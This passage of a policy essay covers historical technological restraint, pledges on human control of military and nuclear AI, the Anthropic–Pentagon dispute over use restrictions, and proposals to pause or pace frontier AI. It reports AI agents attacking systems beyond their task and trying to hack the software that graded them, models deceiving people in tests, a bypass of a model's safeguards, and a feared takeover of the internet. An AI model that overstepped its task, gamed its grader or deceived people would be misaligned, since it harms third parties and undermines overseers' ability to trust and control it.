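CNAS also relies on judgement for its verdicts. It calls the Biological Weapons Convention generally successful despite the secret Soviet programme. Its table gives the bans on cluster munitions and landmines the same grade, though its discussion calls the cluster munitions ban less successful. Both verdicts are defensible, but a stricter grader could count several of the successes as failures.

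### Technologies that people left alone

Treaties are only one way to hold back a technology. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, refrained from pursuing it, or abandoned it after developing it. The list includes restraint that one country chose alone, that several chose together, and that outsiders imposed. He rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case might carry over to advanced AI, but he calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation.

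The candidate cases in his essay for Verfassungsblog vary widely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed, which looks like restraint. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, which suggests that even an imaginary ban can deter investors. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it, so that delay is hardly a precedent for restraint.

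The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The definition therefore covers only cases where someone gave something up. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and work through a set of questions about it.

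They have finished three cases, according to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

- *Geoengineering*, or deliberately altering the climate. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments that would have to come first. The value forgone could reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
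- *Nuclear power*, which some countries limited or abandoned after local protests grew into national movements. The estimated cost is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- *Vaccine challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The estimated cost of doing without them during the Covid pandemic is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

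The estimates are very loose, but they count against the idea that people only give up technologies they don't need. The first two cases support the possibility of a halt. The vaccine trials are closer to an autonomy cap, since researchers knew how to run them but needed an ethics board's approval. AI Impacts attributes the delay to how such boards are judged. Presumably, people blame them for a volunteer's death but not for the deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. A requirement for human approval can evidently survive despite great harm when the approvers have such an incentive to be cautious. A manager who signs off on an AI agent's work may have the opposite incentive if the company notices delays more than mistakes.

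Another eleven entries on the list are plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. They include fracking, airships and dietary restrictions.

### Why the totals cannot settle the claim

Counting cases works best when each one is a separate test, and few of the cases in these datasets are. In Morrow and Jo's data, 29 of the 222 cases on chemical and biological weapons involve major violations. Three of those are actually about banned bullets, and one is a German gas attack in 1945 that, according to the history cited for it, never happened. The 23 cases of confirmed gas attacks come from four wars, with 18 from the First World War. Once gas was in general use on the Western Front, Britain's decision to use it was not independent of Germany's. The CNAS dataset has a similar problem, since 8 of its 44 attempts at arms control concern poison, gas or germs, and CNAS says that the modern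 bans built on ancient ones.

Overlooking weapons that nobody built also distorts success rates. Suppose states try to hold back 100 times and succeed 50 times. If historians record 45 of the failures but only 15 of the successes, the success rate will look like 25%. Lists such as Maas's help recover the missing successes, but they leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate either. Even with 160 confirmed cases, we would need to know whether there were 200 attempts or 20,000.

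This problem probably affects autonomy caps more than halts. A government that cancels a weapon leaves behind contracts, prototypes and engineers angry about the decision, while an officer who decides not to automate a task leaves almost no trace because people go on doing it. Supporters of caps can fairly say that the datasets miss much of their best evidence, but the datasets also miss occasions when someone quietly switched a machine to automatic.

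A better count would cover decisions that machines could already make and record how often people let machines make them. Air-defence crews have had automatic modes for decades, so a good place to begin would be records of when crews used those modes and what their orders allowed. Armed forces probably keep most of those records secret.

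## Government commitments on human control of military AI

Governments have been setting limits on delegation to machines since 2012, although none of those datasets contains a case that is mainly about it. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launch. Most of these commitments are only a sentence or two long, so how much they rule out depends on small differences in wording.

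### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way, and it bans no type of weapon.

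Suppose the army wants a drone that can search for tanks by itself after losing its radio link. The army has to show in realistic tests that the drone will work as expected against an enemy trying to fool it. If the drone can't finish the attack within the time and area the commander intended, it has to stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve the project before formal development and again before the army fields the drone, but nobody has to approve the attack on a particular tank.

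Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include ship defences such as Phalanx, if an operator supervises them. Drones with terminal guidance are also exempt, because a pilot has already picked the target. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, when a limit on delegation would matter most.

At the UN talks in Geneva in 2018, American officials said that "human judgment" does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. By that reading, a crew that launches a Harpy over an area full of enemy radars has exercised judgment, even though no person chooses which radar it hits. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a gun that shoots down missiles can't wait for someone to approve each shot, while a drone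 that targets people in a town needs much closer supervision. But when the requirement varies by weapon, outsiders have very little they can measure to check whether it is being met.

The directive is a modest cap. Senior officials decide whether the armed forces may have a given autonomous weapon, and the remaining decisions are left to commanders. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, since it is the department's own policy. Congress requires notice of any change within 30 days and, through 2029, a yearly report on the autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. The Pentagon has not published a list of weapons that reviewers turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether the process has ever stopped one.

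The 2023 version of the directive was still Pentagon policy in early 2026. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department set up an Autonomous Warfare Command that October. The new command doesn't breach the directive, which suggests that the directive permits a great deal.

### Promises about nuclear launch

In its nuclear posture review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain had promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. That summer, Britain, France and the United States committed to human control in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, using language close to that of the American review.

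The most famous pledge is narrower. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. That wording does not cover the information used to make the decision.

The difference matters because a machine can shape a decision without making it. Suppose an AI system sorts radar and satellite data, tells a president that forty missiles are approaching, and lists three responses in order of preference. The American wording of 2022 covers that system because the system helps inform the decision, but the Biden–Xi wording does not, as long as the president chooses. The Soviet duty crew with its three-question checklist would arguably have satisfied the Biden–Xi wording too. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries about this kind of influence. He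 expects AI to shorten the time for judgment and to give commanders menus of options that leave out creative ways to end a crisis.

Other governments have been slower to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration on responsible military AI that included a sentence on such control, but the final version, published in November, omitted it. Dozens of countries endorsed the final version.

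US law adds a limited commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. In 2023, four members of Congress from both parties proposed banning federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass. In December 2024, Congress instead made it US policy that the Pentagon's use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. This policy is firmer than a posture review, which the next administration can replace, but it does not make violations an offence or appoint an inspector. It also addresses how a president's decision is carried out more than the warning that led to it.

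In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over these systems and to publish policies confirming it. More than a hundred countries voted in favour, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The American vote seems odd because the United States had already promised much the same thing. Plausibly, governments are more willing to make a promise in their own words than to accept one drafted by countries without nuclear weapons, which might later ask for proof.

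Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. He calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or means of accountability, or held sustained talks about how each would apply it. He wants a formal commitment from the main nuclear powers, regular reports on where their armed forces use AI, independent audits, and technical "firebreaks" that would stop an automated action from leading to nuclear escalation. Like the coded locks on American warheads, a firebreak would not depend on an officer remembering the policy.

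### The Trump–Xi understanding

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. By his account, the agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. Reuters quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke of launching a "major military operation". The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a target, while the last would require a person only at the start. Under the last version, a general could order an invasion and send ten thousand drones to find their own targets.

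"Involved" is also a weaker word than "decides". A human who gives the first order and then does nothing more is involved, though Rasmussen, the former NATO chief, would count that person as out of the loop. Directive 3000.09 already requires more than this, so on the narrowest reading of the commitment, the United States gave up nothing that its own policy allowed.

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that rivalry over AI would not affect it. He evidently meant this as reassurance, because a promise that handicaps neither side gives neither a reason to break it. A critic could read the same words as an admission that the promise demands little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect states to keep such a promise, and would learn little from their keeping it. In the two-state game, Bessent was describing a case where neither side sees much advantage in delegating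 (g).

The understanding could still be useful. If the two leaders repeat it in writing, their officials will have to define "major", and they could set the threshold low. A shared phrase also gives each side grounds to object if the other openly violates it. The 2024 pledge also began as a sentence in an account of a meeting, and two years later officials from three nuclear powers were reportedly discussing a mutual commitment.

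### The Geneva talks

While Bessent was speaking, diplomats in Geneva were in the last hours of a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the 1980 rules on mines and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. They had been discussing autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2014. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

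Counts of the states that wanted binding rules vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of 98, from the middle of the week. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, gives a figure above 100. The convention has 128 members, so the campaign's 98 states made up about 77% of them if all 98 belong to it.

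That majority could not act alone, because the convention works by consensus. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept blocking formal negotiations, so delegates met informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Reuters had reported in September that opposition from the same two countries was putting the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026).

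Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over successive drafts. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but most of his account concerns the drafts' wording.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
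| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold heard that Russia's chief delegate had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Government experts will report in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

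The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. There is some reason for optimism, since states that oppose binding rules agreed to keep working on a text, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the regulations they suggest could still be legally binding. But each country that resisted in November keeps its veto.

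The failure may not show that most states were unwilling to limit autonomy, because a consensus rule can defeat very popular proposals. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. A single refusal would then be weak evidence about the other countries' views.

The refusals in Geneva followed a pattern. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. These five countries all have advanced arms industries, a dangerous neighbour, or both. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Some of the treaty's supporters would give up little by signing it, just as many members of the landmine ban never expected to need mines.

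The supporters could negotiate their treaty outside this convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 after talks under it disappointed them. Løvold thinks they will have to. Doing so would probably produce clearer rules and attract many signatures, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons in a major war would probably stay out.

### What each commitment asks for

Set side by side, the commitments become weaker or less popular as they approach weapons that armies want to use.

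| Commitment | What it requires | Scope | Who checks | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgment | American weapons, with exemptions | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress | Low, mostly slower approval |
| US posture review, 2022 | A human in the loop for critical actions | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | Nobody outside | Low while submarines are safe |
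| Joint paper with Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement | The three countries' nuclear weapons | Nobody outside | Low, for the same reason |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody outside | Almost none |
| Trump–Xi, 2026 | A human "involved" | "Major" military operations | Nobody, as far as Bessent described | Almost none |
| Binding rules sought in Geneva | Limits still to be negotiated | Autonomous weapons of all parties | Undecided | Potentially high |

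People who favour caps can point to the first five rows. Leaders of hostile powers have said more than once, without much bargaining, that people should make the most serious decisions. The promise remained in place after a change of American president, and the new president's version covered more kinds of weapon. If Schelling is right about focal points, "a human decides" is the sort of rule rivals would settle on.

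Critics can point to the last row, where the biggest military powers refused a binding limit that almost a hundred governments had asked for on weapons that armies are developing now. One of those powers refused within a day of a presidential promise on the same subject, which suggests the promise was easy to make because it was vague.

The United States seems to want the freedom to delegate targeting decisions to weapons, as well as protection from countries that would cheat on a treaty. Cheating is a serious worry because autonomy is hard to check and an enemy could break a treaty with a software update. A government could therefore refuse a treaty and still intend to keep people in charge. But if cheating were Washington's only concern, one would expect it to have adopted a strict rule for its own forces and objected only to signing it alongside Russia. Its own rule lets a commander launch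 a weapon that picks its targets.

The pattern also makes the nuclear pledges less useful as precedents. They show leaders keeping control of a decision they personally want to control. None of the six rows shows a government accepting a limit that requires it to give up something and that another government can check. Only a company made such a sacrifice to limit military autonomy in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

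American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts of what followed. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

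On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause within three days, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

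Amodei refused, and his reasons affect what sort of precedent this is. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called partially autonomous weapons vital to democracies and granted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's AI isn't reliable enough and that proper guardrails don't exist yet. The Pentagon did not accept his offer to help with research to improve reliability.

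Anthropic was therefore asking for a temporary cap, which would become harder to defend as AI grew more reliable. Amodei also objected to mass surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. That objection would still apply if AI became more accurate.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk a few days later, and his department ordered its technology removed within 180 days. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the deadline expired. By OpenAI's account, the contract permits all lawful purposes but bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human to approve each target, and the Pentagon can change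 it.

#### The government's case

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the dispute was more about who sets the cap on autonomy than whether to have one. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would agree that voters should be able to remove whoever makes the rules for war.

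The department also feared losing a tool during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, and a Pentagon official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limit on the Pentagon's use of its model was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. This was a much weaker cap than a coded lock on a warhead because it depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

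#### Two courts, two answers

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also held that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a 2018 law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from performing work the department considered authorised. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority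 found that the lack of a remote "kill switch" did not remove this concern, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the department will need new versions. The majority also considered the company's motives irrelevant.

The majority's reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI companies will enforce caps. Training a model to refuse is the obvious way to strengthen a limit that exists only on paper, but the majority treated the company's ability to do that as the security risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson said she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly restricts how customers use its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

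#### What the dispute is a precedent for

Unlike most of the governments that made pledges, Anthropic gave something up to keep its commitment. It risked a large contract and its business with other defence contractors, and it held its position after the threats became real. It also kept building more capable models. This is close to what supporters of caps predict, which is that a developer will refuse to stop improving its system but will accept losses to limit what the system may do alone.

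The cap did not restrain the Pentagon for long, though. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. A single supplier's limit works only if the customer cannot go elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department could. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had to negotiate or do without their models. But the developers would have faced the same problem as states in an arms race, since each could win the contract by giving way.

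On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 20 November, Morse judged that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the designation stands, and a company that wants to sell AI to the American military has a strong reason to leave decisions about autonomy to the buyer.

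## Attempts to halt or slow AI capability

Anthropic and its rivals kept training more capable models throughout Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. People have been asking these companies to stop since 2023. No government has ordered a halt to training advanced AI, and the leading companies have not agreed on one, though by autumn 2026 several of their chief executives wanted to slow down.

### Calls for a pause and a ban

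In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for a government moratorium if they did not agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market would have continued.

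No lab announced a pause. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Joining a pause might therefore have changed little for the company, but it still did not join. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company in July. By September, the institute was asking governments for rules in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

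Critics asked what the labs would have done with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone much. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to give time to set up regulators and outside audits, which do not depend on having powerful models to study.

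The next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, dropped the six-month limit. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates among them, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. But the statement gives no way to tell which models the ban would cover, so a company could accept it and keep training.

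The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, drafted a treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took by Epoch AI's estimate. The limit is this low because algorithms keep improving, which lets developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Inspectors would monitor all but the smallest clusters of AI chips, and people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition, but neither has taken up the proposal.

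### Bills and an accord

California's SB 1047, which often comes up in arguments about halting AI, would have let developers keep training. It would have required them to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

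Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing California's SB 1047 seem to support the case for autonomy caps. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, though it mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom had opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The burden on those companies probably mattered to him at least as much as whether the law targeted capability or decisions.

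After the veto, the office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, complained that American policymakers had placed no binding restrictions on companies building extremely powerful AI. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

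The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Models on sale today can deceive people in tests, so the bill would ban existing products unless regulators define "deceive" narrowly. Companies would fight such a ban much harder than a ban on systems nobody has built.

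Six days later, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

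### From stopping to pacing

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was proposing a slowdown himself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

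Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the software that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

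He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder to get, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. In the two-state game, this lowers g for a country tempted to cheat. But a speed limit is a matter of degree, which Schelling thought was harder for rivals to settle on than a simple line.

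At the end of November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The delay is a capability halt, though a brief one by a single company. The 14-day wait is closer to a use restriction, because Anthropic can sell the model during that time but cannot use it for that research.

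Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, delaying the whole field by 14 days would hold the best score back by about half a point, a six-week delay by 1.6 points, and the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter by 7 points. These figures overstate the effect of a delay by Anthropic alone, because other companies will keep working. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, 5 points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* of that month. Eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

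A company with such a short lead could lose it by pausing alone for six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not seem worried. They may have thought the delay too small to matter, or hoped that a law would soon slow Anthropic's rivals too. Amodei wants such a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. If six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from disaster, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Others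 think even the slowdown goes too far. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that market forces already made companies careful and that no new laws were needed, according to the Associated Press.

### Limits on rivals, customers and paperwork

Governments and companies have adopted several measures that people sometimes confuse with a halt. Only the measures in the first two rows of the table would make the leading developers stop, and nobody has adopted either.

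| Measure | Who has to hold back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, proposed in 2023 | Every AI lab | Work on models up to GPT-4's level |
| Sanders–Casar bill, proposed in 2026 | Developers of the most advanced AI | Less advanced AI |
| American chip export controls | China and some other countries | Everything in American labs |
| EU computing threshold | Nobody, if developers meet their duties | Training at any scale |
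| Restricted release of a model | Most customers | Training, and use by chosen customers |

#### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy, and only with a licence, according to Reuters. The controls do limit capability, and they cost American chipmakers sales. But like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, they hold back a country that is behind, so they provide little evidence about whether the United States would slow its own AI development.

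The export controls could make a later halt easier or harder. Officials who track chips for export licences are learning a skill that treaty inspectors would need. But Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tries to build its own supply, and a country that makes its own chips has less reason to let foreign inspectors count them.

One export order briefly went further than the letters had asked. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government told it to suspend access to that model and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has since released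 newer versions of both models, so the order did not stop their development. But it shows that the US government can shut off a leading model within hours, without a new law.

#### Computing thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly half of what GPT-4 took. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that does all this can train a model using a thousand times as many calculations. The threshold would still help anyone designing a halt, because it gets companies to measure and report the quantity a halt would limit.

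#### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others gained the same hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much the model improved on finding flaws in practice. By June Anthropic was selling a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

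OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months. Both companies temporarily gave up sales or attention, but each had already built its model. A restricted release gives defenders a head start and resembles a temporary ban on possession by everyone except the developer and its chosen partners.

### A model with less skill at hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

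This is a real but small precedent for limiting capability. The limit applies regardless of who uses the model or what they allow it to do, and Moonshot gave up something useful, since security teams want the same skills to test their own systems. But it gave up only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, which had scored 33% (9.5 of 57.5 points), so the hacking score still more than doubled.

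Moonshot had a reason to limit capability that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly lack. In November it published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can now download it, remove its refusals and run it without supervision. A developer cannot cap a model's autonomy after releasing its weights, so the usual argument for capping autonomy is backwards for open models, where the developer controls only what the model can do. Even that control is incomplete because people who download the weights can train the model on the missing material.

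### Barring a combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed limiting both AI capability and autonomy, though he began with capability alone. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed hard limits on the computing power used to train a model and on how fast the model may run, with security features in the chips to verify both. He argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI within those limits.

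Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* also addresses autonomy, describing the AI to avoid as one that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Each is useful without the others. A program that predicts protein shapes excels at one task but takes no actions, a self-driving car acts alone but only drives, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but only responds to questions. A system with all three traits could replace people outright, or pursue its own plans against their wishes. He would limit computing power to keep companies from building such a system, and would hold developers to stricter safety rules and heavier liability as a system came closer to combining all three.

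A developer could then choose what to give up, building either a highly capable scientific tool that never acts alone or an independent agent that handles only invoices. This is more attractive than halting everything, and it puts the strictest rules on the systems that worry people most.

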